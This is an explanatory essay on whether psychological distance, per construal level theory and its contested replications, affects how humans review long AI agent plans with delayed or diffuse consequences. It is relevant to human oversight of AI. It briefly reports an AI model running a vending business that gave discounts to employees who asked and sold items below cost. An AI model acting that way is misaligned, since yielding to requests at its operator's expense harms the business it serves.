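# Construal level effects and human review of long-horizon AI agent plans

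## Reviewing long AI agent plans, and the theory of psychological distance

Construal level theory, from social psychology, holds that people picture things more abstractly the further those things are from their own here and now. Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope published the first test of the idea in 1998, and researchers have since applied it to subjects including voting, negotiation and cyber security. Reviewing plans written by AI agents is a newer application. People now approve plans that software will carry out over hours or days, and some of the consequences arrive months after approval. If distance changes how a reviewer pictures a consequence, it may also change whether the reviewer approves the step that causes it.

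### Agents, plans and reviewers

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions to pursue a goal, rather than only answering as a simple chatbot does. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) adds to this definition that agents use outside tools and resources and work over time with only limited or occasional human oversight. An agent breaks its goal into smaller ones, runs programs, edits files or sends messages, and chooses its next action based on the results.

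A plan is the list of steps that an agent proposes before it acts. The reviewer is the person who approves, edits or rejects it. The reviewer usually reads a page of ordinary text with the goal at the top and numbered steps below, each a line or two long. The steps describe what the agent will do, but the page shows their consequences only if the agent or the interface designer adds them.

Approving a single action is a narrower task than approving a whole plan. The agent asks to run a particular command or send a particular message, the reviewer can read the exact text, and the effect often follows within seconds. A reviewer approving a plan gives one verdict on many steps before any of them has run. The plan only summarizes those steps, since the details depend on what the agent finds along the way. Steps that look harmless individually may do damage together, as when one step deletes old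 backups and a later one overwrites the only remaining copy. After approving the plan, the reviewer may not look again until the agent finishes or stops to ask something.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) use the example of a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour to explain the problem with reviewing every action. If she approves each reply, she loses the time the agent was supposed to save, but if she only checks the overall pattern occasionally, she learns of some harms too late, because they take shape across many small actions. Baum and colleagues propose that people do more of the work in advance by setting rules, limits and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask, and that they inspect the records afterwards and revise the rules.

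In plan approval, as in that proposal, the person decides before the agent acts. But the reviewer judges specific steps that the agent wrote, rather than writing general rules. A good verdict therefore depends heavily on how well the reviewer can foresee what those steps will do.

### How long the tasks have become

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of the length of tasks that agents can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long their successful attempts take. It then fits a curve that relates this human time to an agent's chance of success. The agent's "50% time horizon" is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty, not the agent's running time, which is typically several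 times shorter on the tasks it completes.

METR's older tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update of 20 November 2026, extended the measurements to much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The week is a rough figure because most of the human times in the new task set are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's method, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3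 in either direction.

Results from everyday work are more modest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a company report from September, describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished only 46% of real research tasks of two to four human hours without help. The tasks are much shorter if agents must succeed 80% of the time. The commentator Ramez Naam used the companies' internal data to estimate a length of about nine minutes for Google's agents and 16 for OpenAI's. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) explains that real work is far messier than benchmark tasks. So a reviewer may well receive a proposal for several days of work from a system that still often fails at much shorter jobs.

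Agents are also weaker where nobody can check the result quickly. Developers train models largely on problems with automatically checkable answers, and that training is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of METR's new tests, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers to use, and the staff judged none of them useful. A loss that arrives eight months after the work is finished is slow to confirm, so agents may plausibly be least dependable about the late consequences that a human reviewer is there to catch, though METR did not test this.

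None of these figures covers what happens after the agent stops. Here, a "long-horizon plan" means one with many steps and effects that continue well after approval, even if an agent could complete it in an afternoon.

### Delayed and diffuse effects

A delayed effect appears long after the step that causes it. A diffuse effect spreads over many people or places, and is small for each but possibly large in total. An effect can be both, as with a slow leak of pollution, but it is often only one. A one-cent price rise that reaches every customer at once is diffuse, and a lawsuit that may hit a single company years after the mistake is delayed.

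A small real case shows how such effects can go unnoticed. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in an office. As Gardhouse and colleagues recount, Claude found suitable drinks, adjusted its stock to employees' tastes and seemed at first to do well. It also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. By the end of the month the business had lost money. The sums were trivial, and no single sale would have alarmed someone approving sales one by one.

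Later sections reuse one invented example, and all of its figures are invented too. A company asks an agent to cut its data storage bill, and the agent returns a plan of 18 steps. Most are routine. Two need thought:

- **Step 6** shortens log retention, the period for which the company keeps records of what its computer systems have done. This saves $9,000 a month. It also carries a 20% chance of a $400,000 loss at an audit at the end of month 8, because the auditors may ask for records that no longer exist.
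- **Step 14** moves rarely opened files to slower, cheaper disks. This saves $2,000 a week, and costs each of the company's 50,000 users 20 seconds a week in waiting.

The possible loss in step 6 is delayed and would fall on one company on one date, if it happens at all. The cost in step 14 begins immediately and is spread out. The arithmetic that determines whether either step is worth approving comes later, but a reviewer could have every number above on the screen and still give some of them too little weight.

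Baum and colleagues draw on a philosophical distinction between narrow reasons that are close to an action and broad reasons that are remote from it. A driver's reason to brake now is narrow, while the plan to get home safely rather than quickly is broad. A self-driving car can respond correctly to every narrow reason and still fail to follow the driver's broader plan. Similarly, Step 6 could pass a narrow check because shorter retention does free up storage, even though it works against the company's broader interest in passing its audit.

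### The theory

Psychological distance is how far something seems from the self, here and now. Trope and Liberman (2010), in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*, name four ways in which a thing can be distant:

- in time, as next year is more distant than tomorrow;
- in space, as another country is more distant than the next room;
- socially, as a stranger is more distant than a friend;
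- in likelihood, as an event with a 5% chance is more distant from reality than one with a 95% chance.

All four distances are measured from the person doing the thinking, and Trope and Liberman argue that they should therefore affect thought in similar ways.

The audit loss in step 6 is distant in time and in likelihood. The users in step 14 are mostly strangers to the reviewer, so their lost seconds are socially distant, and perhaps spatially distant too. The number of users is not one of the four distances, so the theory applies to diffuse effects only to the extent that the people affected seem remote. It does not explain why a reviewer struggles to feel the difference between 500 users and 50,000.

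In psychology, a construal is how someone pictures a thing, and construal level is how abstract or concrete that picture is. A high-level construal keeps the central, goal-relevant features and drops the particulars, while a low-level construal includes detail and context. *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan, et al., 2015) gives the example of a piece of pie, which a person can picture as a homemade blueberry pie with a lattice crust or as a dessert. Similarly, a reviewer can picture step 6 as deleting particular records on a particular date or as "saving money on storage".

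According to the theory, people think more abstractly about distant things because general features change less than details do from one situation to another. Soderberg and colleagues give the example of a request to play a CD, which makes sense only to someone who has CDs at hand. A request to play some music works in far more places and periods, and with far more people. Similarly, someone planning for next year cannot know most of the details but can be fairly confident about the purpose. On this account, abstraction helps people think about what they cannot see and is not in itself irrational.

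In the theory, the direct effect of distance is to make people's mental picture more abstract. The downstream effect is that people with a more abstract picture give more weight to central features and less to secondary ones, which changes their judgements and choices. Soderberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Liviatan, Trope and Liberman in which people rated short stories. Some readers believed that the writer took the same courses as they did, and others that the writer took different ones, which made the writer seem more distant. Readers in the second group gave more weight to the quality of the writing and less to the writer's ability in an irrelevant field. Distance seems to have improved their judgement, since a story's rating should reflect the quality of the writing.

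How a reviewer who thinks abstractly will judge a plan therefore depends heavily on which features they treat as central. One reviewer who pictures step 6 abstractly might see "cheaper storage" and overlook the audit, while another might see "keeping the company out of trouble" and reject the step at once.

The theory has a second gap. It predicts a relative shift towards the abstract, but Soderberg and colleagues point out that this could happen because people attend more to general features, less to details, or both. Thinking harder about the purpose of step 6 does no harm if the reviewer still keeps the 20% and the $400,000 in mind, but forgetting those numbers does, because the decision depends on them.

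### Measuring abstraction

Researchers usually measure the direct effect with the Behavior Identification Form (BIF), which Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner published in 1989. It lists 25 everyday actions and gives two descriptions of each, one of the means and one of the purpose. For locking a door, the choices are "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". The score is the number of times a person picks the purpose, and a higher score indicates more abstract thinking. In Liberman and Trope's 1998 study, people who imagined doing the activities next year chose the purposes more often than people who imagined doing them tomorrow.

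Each item makes people choose between the two descriptions, so the form measures only which one they prefer. It cannot show whether a person who chose "securing the house" had stopped thinking about the key.

To compare results from different questionnaires, researchers convert them to effect sizes. The common one, *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group typically vary:

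*d* = (average of the distant group − average of the near group) / standard deviation

Suppose the "next year" group averages 16 on the BIF, the "tomorrow" group averages 14, and the standard deviation is 4. Then *d* is 2/4, or 0.5. A related measure, *g*, is *d* with a small downward correction for small samples; with 40 people in total, it would be about 0.49. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even with a medium effect, the groups overlap heavily. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen member of the "next year" group outscores a randomly chosen member of the "tomorrow" group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

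Soderberg and colleagues pooled 267 experiments and found that distance had a medium-sized effect on both abstraction and later judgements, a conclusion that researchers now dispute. Even if it holds, we cannot use an effect size on the BIF to calculate how many plans reviewers would wrongly approve. Reviewers might think more abstractly about step 6 and still reach the same verdict because the case for or against it is clear enough.

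### The question for plan review

If reviewers approve step 6 more readily when the audit is at the end of month 8 than when it is next week, that alone would not show that distance distorted their judgment. A later audit also changes the facts, so a sensible verdict may change too. The company collects more of its monthly savings before any loss, and has more time to change its mind and start keeping its logs again. It may also have sound financial reasons to value later money less, which is the subject of research on delay discounting.

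A cleaner test of whether distance itself changes reviewers' verdicts would keep the stated facts constant and change the start date of the whole plan. Two groups would read the same 18 steps, with the same sums, the same 20% chance and the same interval between approval of the first saving and the audit, but one group would be told that the agent starts tomorrow and the other that it starts next year. For step 14, the number of users and the seconds lost would stay the same, and only the users' location would differ. No experiment of this kind appears to have been published on people who review agents' plans. The evidence on this question comes from laboratory studies of distance, which mostly concern other decisions, and from studies of reviewers that did not vary distance.

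## Does distance make people think more abstractly?

Construal level theory can explain errors in plan review only if distance makes people's mental picture more abstract, which is called the direct effect. If it does not, a reviewer who approves step 6 too readily is making some other mistake, and a remedy aimed at abstraction may not correct it. Psychologists have run well over a hundred experiments on the direct effect since 1998. The early ones were mostly small and reported strong effects, but the largest recent one found very little effect.

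### The early experiments

Liberman and Trope's 1998 experiment, which compared "tomorrow" with "next year", had 32 participants. They answered 19 of the 25 BIF items, because the researchers had dropped six that didn't suit them, including "joining the army" and "chopping down a tree". In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2026), Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues repeated the experiment on a far larger scale and calculated the original effect size as *d* = 0.92. With an effect that large, a randomly chosen member of the "next year" group would outscore a randomly chosen member of the "tomorrow" group about 74% of the time.

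But a sample of 32 people is too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 0.18 to 1.66, so the true effect could have been anywhere from small to very large.

In 2006 Kentaro Fujita and colleagues tested spatial distance. They asked 68 students at a university in New York City to imagine that they had moved to a new apartment. Some read that it was just outside New York, under 3 miles away, and others that it was just outside Los Angeles, over 3,000 miles away. The students then imagined doing 13 of the BIF's actions in the new apartment and chose a description for each. Those who imagined Los Angeles chose more descriptions that stated the action's purpose, with *d* = 0.55 and an interval from 0.06 to 1.03.

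Researchers also found effects without the BIF. Soderberg and colleagues describe another experiment by Fujita's team, in which New York University students watched a video and wrote down what they saw. Students who believed the video was set at the university's campus in Florence used more abstract language than those who believed it was set in Manhattan. This is in some ways better evidence than a BIF score, since the students wrote their own descriptions instead of choosing between two provided ones. In an experiment on likelihood, Cheryl Wakslak and colleagues gave people practice items from a test of recognising objects from fragments of a picture. People who thought they had only a 5% chance of taking the full test later were better at seeing the whole object than people who thought they had a 95% chance.

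The small samples can make published effects look larger than they are. With 32 people in two equal groups, a difference has to reach about 0.72 standard deviations to pass the usual test of statistical significance. If journals print only significant results, every published experiment of that size will report an effect of at least 0.72, even if the true effect is 0.1. Calderon and colleagues found that the median experiment on the direct effect had 70 participants. Half of the earlier experiments had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was 0.68 standard deviations or larger.

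### Correcting for unpublished results

In a meta-analysis, Soderberg and colleagues pooled 125 published and unpublished studies of the direct effect of distance on abstraction, which gives a more precise estimate than any single study can. The average effect was *g* = 0.475, with an interval from 0.405 to 0.545. Laboratories with no ties to Liberman or Trope found effects as large as laboratories with ties to them did. The effects also held steady over the years, whereas effects often shrink when early results were flukes.

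Effects were larger when people imagined a distance (0.55) than when researchers presented it as real (0.35), as with a class that a student would actually take next year. Reviewers deal with real dates and real users, so the lower figure is probably more relevant to them. Effects were also much weaker in online studies than in laboratory studies.

To look for missing studies, Soderberg and colleagues plotted each study's effect against its precision. Small studies vary more by chance, so their results should scatter widely on both sides of the average. If there are too few results on the weaker side, researchers may not have published them. The plot showed this pattern. A standard correction called trim and fill, which adds imaginary studies until the plot is symmetrical, added 39 and reduced the average effect to 0.299.

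Soderberg and colleagues did not adopt the lower figure. A plot can also be lopsided because the studies really differ, for example in how strongly they manipulated distance, and in that case the correction lowers the estimate too much. The researchers also pointed out that imprecise questionnaires make effects look smaller than they are, and they treated the two possible biases as offsetting each other. That choice is defensible, but they acknowledged that nobody can tell whether the biases are similar in size.

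In a 2024 preprint that Calderon and colleagues summarize, Maier and colleagues reanalyzed the same data with a newer method and estimated that the direct effect, corrected for publication bias, was near zero. They also found far more positive results in the literature than studies with so little statistical power should produce. Their method, robust Bayesian meta-analysis, fits many models of how publication bias might have worked and averages their estimates, giving more weight to the models that fit the data better.

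Critics argue that this method can erase real effects. A Replication Index blog post, *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, explains how. Suppose the true average effect is 0.20 but the data are weak. The method assumes that effects near zero are the most plausible, which may pull the estimate down to 0.10. It then averages that estimate with models in which the effect is exactly zero. If both kinds of model get equal weight, the final estimate is 0.05.

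*A meta-analyst should make informed decisions*, a preprint, tested the same method on data from large replication projects. Those projects published every result, so their data had no publication bias, but the method repeatedly indicated bias. The likely reason is that researchers who plan their samples well use few people to study a large effect and many to study a small one. This produces the same lopsided plot as leaving failed studies unpublished.

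Neither critique is about construal research in particular, so neither shows that 0.299 or 0.475 was right. Replication Index, the blog that defends weak effects against overcorrection, had already judged this field harshly using a different method. Its post *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022) took 3,970 test results from 200 articles on construal level and examined how far the significant ones passed the significance threshold. Well-powered studies produce many results that pass easily, whereas luck and selective reporting produce many that barely pass. From this pattern, the post estimated that only about 14% of all the tests researchers ran, reported or not, came out significant. The estimate is rough because the 200 articles also contain tests unrelated to the theory. The post predicted that a large replication project, then in preparation, would find an effect below 0.2.

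All of these corrections depend on guesses about unpublished studies. Large new experiments avoid this problem if the researchers set their plans in advance and publish whatever they find.

### Larger experiments with plans fixed in advance

Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood ran such an experiment on 520 students at the University of California, Davis, in *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* To make the distance vivid, they had each student read a reminder of the current date, pick out the date one day or one year ahead, and spend a minute imagining life on that day before starting the BIF. They excluded students who chose the wrong date or later misremembered the time frame, along with a few others, which left 485.

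The "one year" group chose an average of 13.88 purposes out of 25, and the "one day" group chose 12.60. The effect size was 0.276, with an interval from 0.097 to 0.455. This is good evidence that the effect can occur, but it is much smaller than the meta-analysis average. Sánchez and colleagues, including Ledgerwood, who had co-written the meta-analysis, concluded that the earlier average was probably too high. The largest previous experiment they listed that combined distance with the BIF was an unpublished one from 2009 by Yoav Bar-Anan, with 897 people. In that experiment, people who thought about the more distant future chose slightly fewer purposes (an effect size of −0.18).

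Replication Index had made its prediction about a project led by Calderon and colleagues, who published the results in April 2026. Seventy-eight laboratories in 27 countries and regions collected usable data from 11,775 people. The study was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected any data. The participants' average age was under 22, and about 69% were women.

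The team chose its materials in ways that should have favored the theory. They tested five measures of abstraction on a computer and kept the BIF, the only one that worked as intended. When they told people to imagine events in abstract or concrete terms, BIF scores moved by *d* = 1.42, so the form responds to changes in how abstractly people think. The team also avoided studies that others had already failed to replicate, and asked the original researchers for their materials. Fujita's team supplied instructions that differed from those in its published article, and the replication used the supplied version because it was the one the students had read.

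Each participant took part in one of four experiments. Those on time and space repeated the experiments of 1998 and 2006, with local cities in place of New York and Los Angeles. A Swedish participant, for example, might imagine an apartment just outside Gothenburg or one in Kiruna, over 1,200 kilometers away. The team found no suitable original to copy for social distance or likelihood (their own 2020 attempt to replicate Wakslak's likelihood experiments had failed), so they adapted the same design. In the social experiment, a 24-year-old British woman might picture the actions being done by Hannah, who is 26 and shares her interests, or by Paul, who is 44 and does not. In the likelihood experiment, people imagined helping a friend move. The friend would move only after getting a job, and had either a 95% or a 5% chance of getting it.

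| Distance | Near and distant versions | Purposes chosen, near and distant | Effect on BIF, *d* (95% interval) | Effect on felt distance, *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow; next year | 9.09 and 9.41 of 19 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) | 0.98 |
| Space | Home city; distant city in the same country | 8.31 and 8.41 of 13 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) | 1.22 |
| Social | Similar person; dissimilar person | 10.60 and 9.28 of 25 | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) | 1.58 |
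| Likelihood | 95% chance; 5% chance | 4.53 and 4.62 of 9 | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) | 1.98 |

Only distance in time had an effect in the predicted direction that the researchers could distinguish from zero, and only barely. People who imagined next year chose an average of 0.32 more purposes out of 19 than people who imagined tomorrow, as if one person in three had changed a single answer. A random person from the "next year" group would outscore a random person from the "tomorrow" group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The effect is 9% of the size reported in the 1998 experiment, and a new experiment would need almost 5,000 people to have a good chance of detecting it.

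This small average combines shifts in both directions. Of the 19 actions, five moved clearly in the predicted direction and five clearly the other way.

The last column of the table gives the manipulation checks, which test whether the distances felt different. People rated next year as much more distant than tomorrow, and a 5% chance as much more remote than a 95% chance. So people seem to have felt the distance, but the effect the theory predicts was almost absent. The results also varied no more between laboratories than chance would produce. There was no sign that the effect was strong in some countries or languages and missing in others, or that it was stronger in the laboratory than online.

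### Why the social result went backwards

In the social experiment, people chose fewer abstract descriptions for the dissimilar person, the opposite of what the theory predicts. This happened because on many BIF items the abstract description is also the nicer one. For example, "resisting temptation" can be described as saying "no" or as "showing moral courage", and "cleaning the house" as "vacuuming the floor" or "showing one's cleanliness". Before the main study, Calderon and colleagues asked several hundred people to rate how positive the descriptions sounded, and the abstract ones scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher.

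A participant who likes Hannah more than Paul may therefore describe Hannah's actions in the more flattering way, and score as more abstract without thinking more abstractly. The data fit this explanation. The reversal was strongest on items whose abstract description was much more positive than the concrete one. When the team estimated the effect for items with equally positive descriptions, it fell to 0.006, practically zero.

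This counts against reading the social result as evidence for the opposite theory. It also means earlier BIF experiments on social distance need re-examining, since any manipulation that changes how much people like someone could change the score. The same adjustment hardly changed the results for space and likelihood. For time it raised the effect slightly, from 0.08 to 0.12, so the flattering wording may have hidden a little of the effect. Calderon and colleagues mention recent work by Nguyen and others suggesting that a modified BIF may show larger and more reliable effects of time.

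### Objections to the replication

The journal published two commentaries on the replication. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* defends the theory and argues that the project fell short of the field's own standards. It makes these complaints:

- many participants were inattentive;
- some were not native speakers of the language in which they took the study;
- some translations did not preserve the intended meaning;
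- the manipulations of distance were confusing, weak or mixed up with how positive things seemed;
- the manipulation checks did not check the manipulations that the researchers actually used.

Inattention was common, but it cannot explain much of the gap. After the main task, participants had to pick out from six options how they had been told to imagine the actions, and 17% chose wrongly (21.5% in the time experiment). If everyone who failed had ignored the dates and shown no effect, the effect among the others would be about 0.10 instead of 0.08. About 84% of participants would have had to ignore the dates for inattention alone to shrink a true effect of 0.5 to 0.08. When Calderon and colleagues removed those who failed, the estimate stayed at 0.08, although its interval widened just enough to include zero.

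Poor translation probably doesn't explain most of the shortfall either. The largest group of participants came from the United States, where nobody needed a translation, so a strong effect hidden by bad translations elsewhere should have shown up there. The researchers found no evidence that language or country made a difference. The influence of non-native speakers is harder to rule out this way, because they may have taken part in any of the laboratories. The team's own analysis shows that the complaint about positive wording is right about the social experiment, but it does little to explain the shortfall in the other three.

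The objection to the manipulation checks is stronger. To avoid relying on memory, the team had participants rate a distance from an experiment they had not taken part in. Someone from the space experiment, for example, might rate how distant "something taking place tomorrow" felt. Almost anyone would rate next year as more distant than tomorrow, so these ratings don't show that people in the time experiment kept next year in mind while they chose between descriptions of painting a room.

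This may partly explain why Sánchez and colleagues found a larger effect, since their students had to work out the date and imagine it for a minute. The two experiments differed in other ways too, so this is only a guess. Their intervals also overlap between about 0.10 and 0.16, so a single modest effect could explain both results. The weaker manipulation may be more realistic for plan review. A reviewer who reads "end of month 8" in a list of 18 steps gets about as much help imagining that date as the replication's participants did, and isn't asked to spend a minute imagining it.

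The defenders also reanalyzed some of the replication's data and ran a new replication, and they report that both show an effect of time on construal level. They also point to other recent experiments with large samples and plans fixed in advance. Calderon and colleagues found some effect of time too, so the disagreement is about whether that effect is large enough to matter, and whether space, social distance and likelihood have any comparable effect. The theory treats all four distances as versions of the same thing, so a result for time alone would support only a narrower theory.

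The other commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also raises questions about design and measurement, but it is mainly about how psychologists decide what to do with a theory after a result like this. It recommends that researchers keep their evidence in a form that others can find, combine and reuse, and revise the theory as evidence accumulates, rather than declare it a success or failure. This is sensible advice, though it does not change the estimates. It would help most if the theory's supporters specified in advance which measures and manipulations should produce an effect, and how large the effect should be, since Calderon and colleagues complain that the theory does not specify these things well.

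A separate project avoids some of the objections because it replicated a random sample of 20 published studies from the construal literature instead of a few hand-picked experiments. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a talk at a conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science (SIPS), reported that 19 of the 20 replications failed. Each replication used 2.5 times as many people as the original, for a total of 6,513. The average effect was below *r* = 0.10 (a *d* of about 0.2).

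A study of a few hundred people can easily miss a real but modest effect, so one failed replication is weak evidence against it. Bad luck is a much less likely explanation for 19 failures out of 20, and a different project's translations or comprehension checks can't easily explain them either. The audit's average is still compatible with a small effect, though a smaller one than Sánchez and colleagues found.

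### What a near-zero effect on the BIF rules out

The replication comes close to ruling out a medium or large effect of distance on the choice between means and purposes, at least for young adults who briefly imagine everyday actions. The upper ends of the intervals are 0.16 for time and 0.11 for both space and likelihood. The older figure of about 0.5 is therefore no longer a reasonable estimate for this kind of task.

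These numbers suggest that three features of the storage plan would each do very little to make a reviewer think in terms of purposes: the date of the audit in step 6, the 20% chance of a loss, and the fact that the users in step 14 are strangers. This is an inference, since none of the participants reviewed a plan.

However, the BIF measures only part of abstraction. In the theory, an abstract thinker also sorts things into broader categories and attends to causes more than effects. A reviewer might prefer the concrete description of every action on the BIF but still place step 6 in a broad category such as "routine cleanup", and so never ask about the audit. The multilab replication did not repeat the Florence video or fragmented pictures studies, which tested other kinds of abstraction. The audit's results are a reason to doubt that those findings would hold up much better, but they are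 not a direct test.

The BIF also asks people about familiar actions that carry no risk. Real consequences might make reviewers attend to details even when a plan's steps are distant, which would shrink the effect further. Unfamiliarity might instead enlarge it. People can recall the details of locking a door whatever the date, but a reviewer who cannot picture an audit may fall back on the gist of the plan. Nobody has measured which happens.

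A weak direct effect also doesn't show that reviewers weigh late or remote consequences properly. Distance could change their verdicts without changing how abstractly they think, for example through impatience. Calderon and colleagues similarly ask what explains the large effects on judgement reported in other experiments if distance barely affects abstraction.

Distance is only one of the things that might make a reviewer think abstractly, and the wording of the plan may have a stronger effect. In the replication team's pretests, telling people to think abstractly or concretely changed BIF scores about 18 times as much as the difference between tomorrow and next year did in the main study. An agent that writes "optimize log storage" gives the reviewer an abstract description whether the audit is next week or at the end of month 8.

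## What the theory predicts about judgement, and how the predictions have fared

Reviewers judge plans, so the theory matters to them mainly for its predictions about judgement. Psychologists have drawn many predictions from the idea that people thinking abstractly give more weight to central features. Five of these predictions bear on plan review, and some imply that reviewers would be stricter about distant harms.

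### Desirability and feasibility

Desirability is how much a person values the result of an action, and feasibility is how easy the result is to achieve. In *Temporal Construal* (2003), Trope and Liberman treat desirability as more abstract because it concerns why people act, while feasibility concerns how. They therefore predict that desirability matters more, and feasibility less, when an action is further in the future.

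In one of the 1998 experiments, students at Tel Aviv University chose real course assignments. The topics were either interesting, such as romantic love, or dull, such as the history of social psychology. The readings were either in Hebrew, the students' own language, or in English, which was harder for them. Each student chose one assignment to start immediately and another to start nine weeks later, with a week to finish each. For the immediate assignment, students tended to choose an easy one over an interesting one. For the later assignment they tended to do the opposite, although the delay would not make the work any easier.

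Another experiment asked people how many hours they would spend on various activities, either next week or in a week a year away. They planned 67.5 hours for next week and 81.5 hours for the distant week. People who planned more academic work for next week tended to plan less of everything else (a correlation of −0.42). For the distant week that trade-off disappeared, as if the activities did not compete for the same time.

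*Probability as a psychological distance* (Todorov, Goren and Trope, 2007) applied the same reasoning to unlikely events. As Soderberg and colleagues describe the experiment, people rated how willing they were to sign up for promotional campaigns, some of which would almost certainly take place and some probably would not. When campaigns were less likely, people were more willing to sign up for those that offered something desirable and less willing to sign up for those that were easy to take part in.

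Evidence from replications is thin. FORRT's online replication atlas entry for the 1998 article, *The role of feasibility and desirability considerations*, lists only the multilab study, which repeated the BIF questionnaire but not the choice of assignments.

In the storage plan, the $9,000 a month that step 6 saves concerns desirability. Feasibility includes whether the company's software allows a shorter retention period and who will fix the settings if something breaks. The theory predicts that the reviewer will be more impressed by the saving and less bothered by the work if the plan starts next year instead of tomorrow. The audit loss does not fit this scheme well because it is a bad result of the step, not a difficulty in carrying it out, so the prediction gives no reason to expect the reviewer to overlook it.

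The experiment on planned hours may be more relevant. A manager who approves five agents' plans for next quarter could easily forget that each agent needs somebody to supervise it.

### Arguments for and against

Eyal and colleagues, in *The Pros and Cons of Temporally Near and Distant Action* (2004), found that people consider the arguments against an action only if the arguments for it are good enough, but consider the arguments for it whatever the drawbacks. For example, someone offered a dull, badly paid job does not ask about the commute, but someone who knows the commute is dreadful still wants to know the salary. They concluded that the arguments for an action are more abstract, because the arguments against it depend on them, and should therefore become more prominent the further away the action is in time. They reported that people did think of more arguments for, and fewer against,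 actions in the more distant future.

Checking the benefits first is a sensible way to save effort, because nobody needs to investigate the risks of a step that achieves nothing. Step 6 passes that check easily, so the reviewer should go on to look for objections, but the theory predicts that fewer will come to mind when the plan starts next year. This would matter more if the agent's plan listed only savings, because the reviewer would have to think of every objection unaided. If the plan mentioned the audit next to the saving, the reviewer would not have to think of that objection.

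### Payoffs and probabilities

Trope and Liberman extend the argument to gambles, where the prize determines desirability and the probability of winning resembles feasibility. People who saw a series of lotteries were interested in the size of the prize whether or not they were likely to win it, but they cared much less about the probability when the prize was small. The standard calculation of expected value multiplies the prize by the probability, so neither has priority.

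In a 2002 experiment by Sagristano, Trope and Liberman, people bid money to play 20 gambles, either that day or two months later. The gambles had expected values of $4, $6, $8 or $10, and at each value the chance of winning ranged from 10% to 90%. A gamble worth $10 on average might pay $100 with a 10% chance, or about $11 with a 90% chance. People bid most for the likely small prizes when they would play that day, and most for the unlikely large ones when they would play in two months. With the longer delay, the reasons they gave also shifted from the chance of winning to the size of the prize.

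These gambles offered only gains. If the same shift occurs with losses, distance would make the reviewer give more weight to the $400,000 in step 6 and less to the 20% chance of a loss. The reviewer would then be more reluctant to approve the step when the audit is far away, and would be nearly as reluctant if the chance of a loss were 2%. Such a reviewer would block some good plans.

Other research suggests an error in the opposite direction. *The Effect of Construal Level on Subjective Probability Estimates* reports that people thinking abstractly judged events to be less likely than people thinking concretely did, even when an unrelated task had put them in that frame of mind. This finding is about how people estimate probabilities, whereas the gambling experiment is about how much they use a probability they already have. A reviewer who reads "20%" does not need to estimate anything.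 But one who reads only that shorter retention "may cause problems at audit" may estimate too low a probability when thinking abstractly.

Distance may also make people too sure of their forecasts. Nussbaum, Trope and Liberman gave students in Tel Aviv an essay arguing for Israel's withdrawal from Lebanon, and told some of them that the writer had been instructed to take that side. When the students predicted the writer's behavior the next day, they allowed for the instruction and made more moderate predictions. When they predicted a year ahead, they mostly ignored it and expected the writer to keep supporting withdrawal. Trope and Liberman explain that people base distant predictions on general traits rather than circumstances. A reviewer who has seen an agent behave cautiously in a restricted test might similarly expect caution in month 8, when the restrictions no longer apply, although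 the experiment only tested predictions about a person.

### Central features and side effects

Several experiments concern central and secondary features. In the one on short stories, readers paid more attention to the writing itself when the writer seemed distant. In another, described by Trope and Liberman, people chose between activities that combined a main task with an unrelated task to fill the breaks. One activity paired an interesting main task, such as rating cartoons, with a boring filler, such as checking lists of numbers for discrepancies, and another reversed the two. People strongly preferred the interesting main task when the activity was a few weeks away, but the preference was much weaker when the activity would start in the same session. Ordinary impatience cannot easily explain this difference, since people expected to do both tasks on the same occasion.

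Which features count as central, and so gain weight with distance, depends on the person's goal. In one experiment, two groups considered the same short films, but one group wanted to learn about a topic and the other wanted to cheer themselves up. With distance, the first group's preference for informative films grew stronger, as did the second group's preference for funny ones.

The goal stated at the top of an agent's plan therefore matters. If the goal is "cut the storage bill", the 20 seconds a week that each user loses in step 14 is a side effect, and distance should reduce its weight. If the goal is "give users a good service at lower cost", the waiting time is part of the goal, and distance should increase its weight. The theory makes no definite prediction about side effects until somebody specifies what the reviewer thinks the plan is for, and a reviewer may adopt the agent's wording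 of the goal.

Soderberg and colleagues examined whether distance makes people attend more to central features or less to secondary ones. They compared experiments that measured only the use of abstract information with experiments that measured only the use of concrete information. The effects were about the same size, which suggests that distance does both. Like their other averages, this comparison relies on a literature that probably exaggerates the effects.

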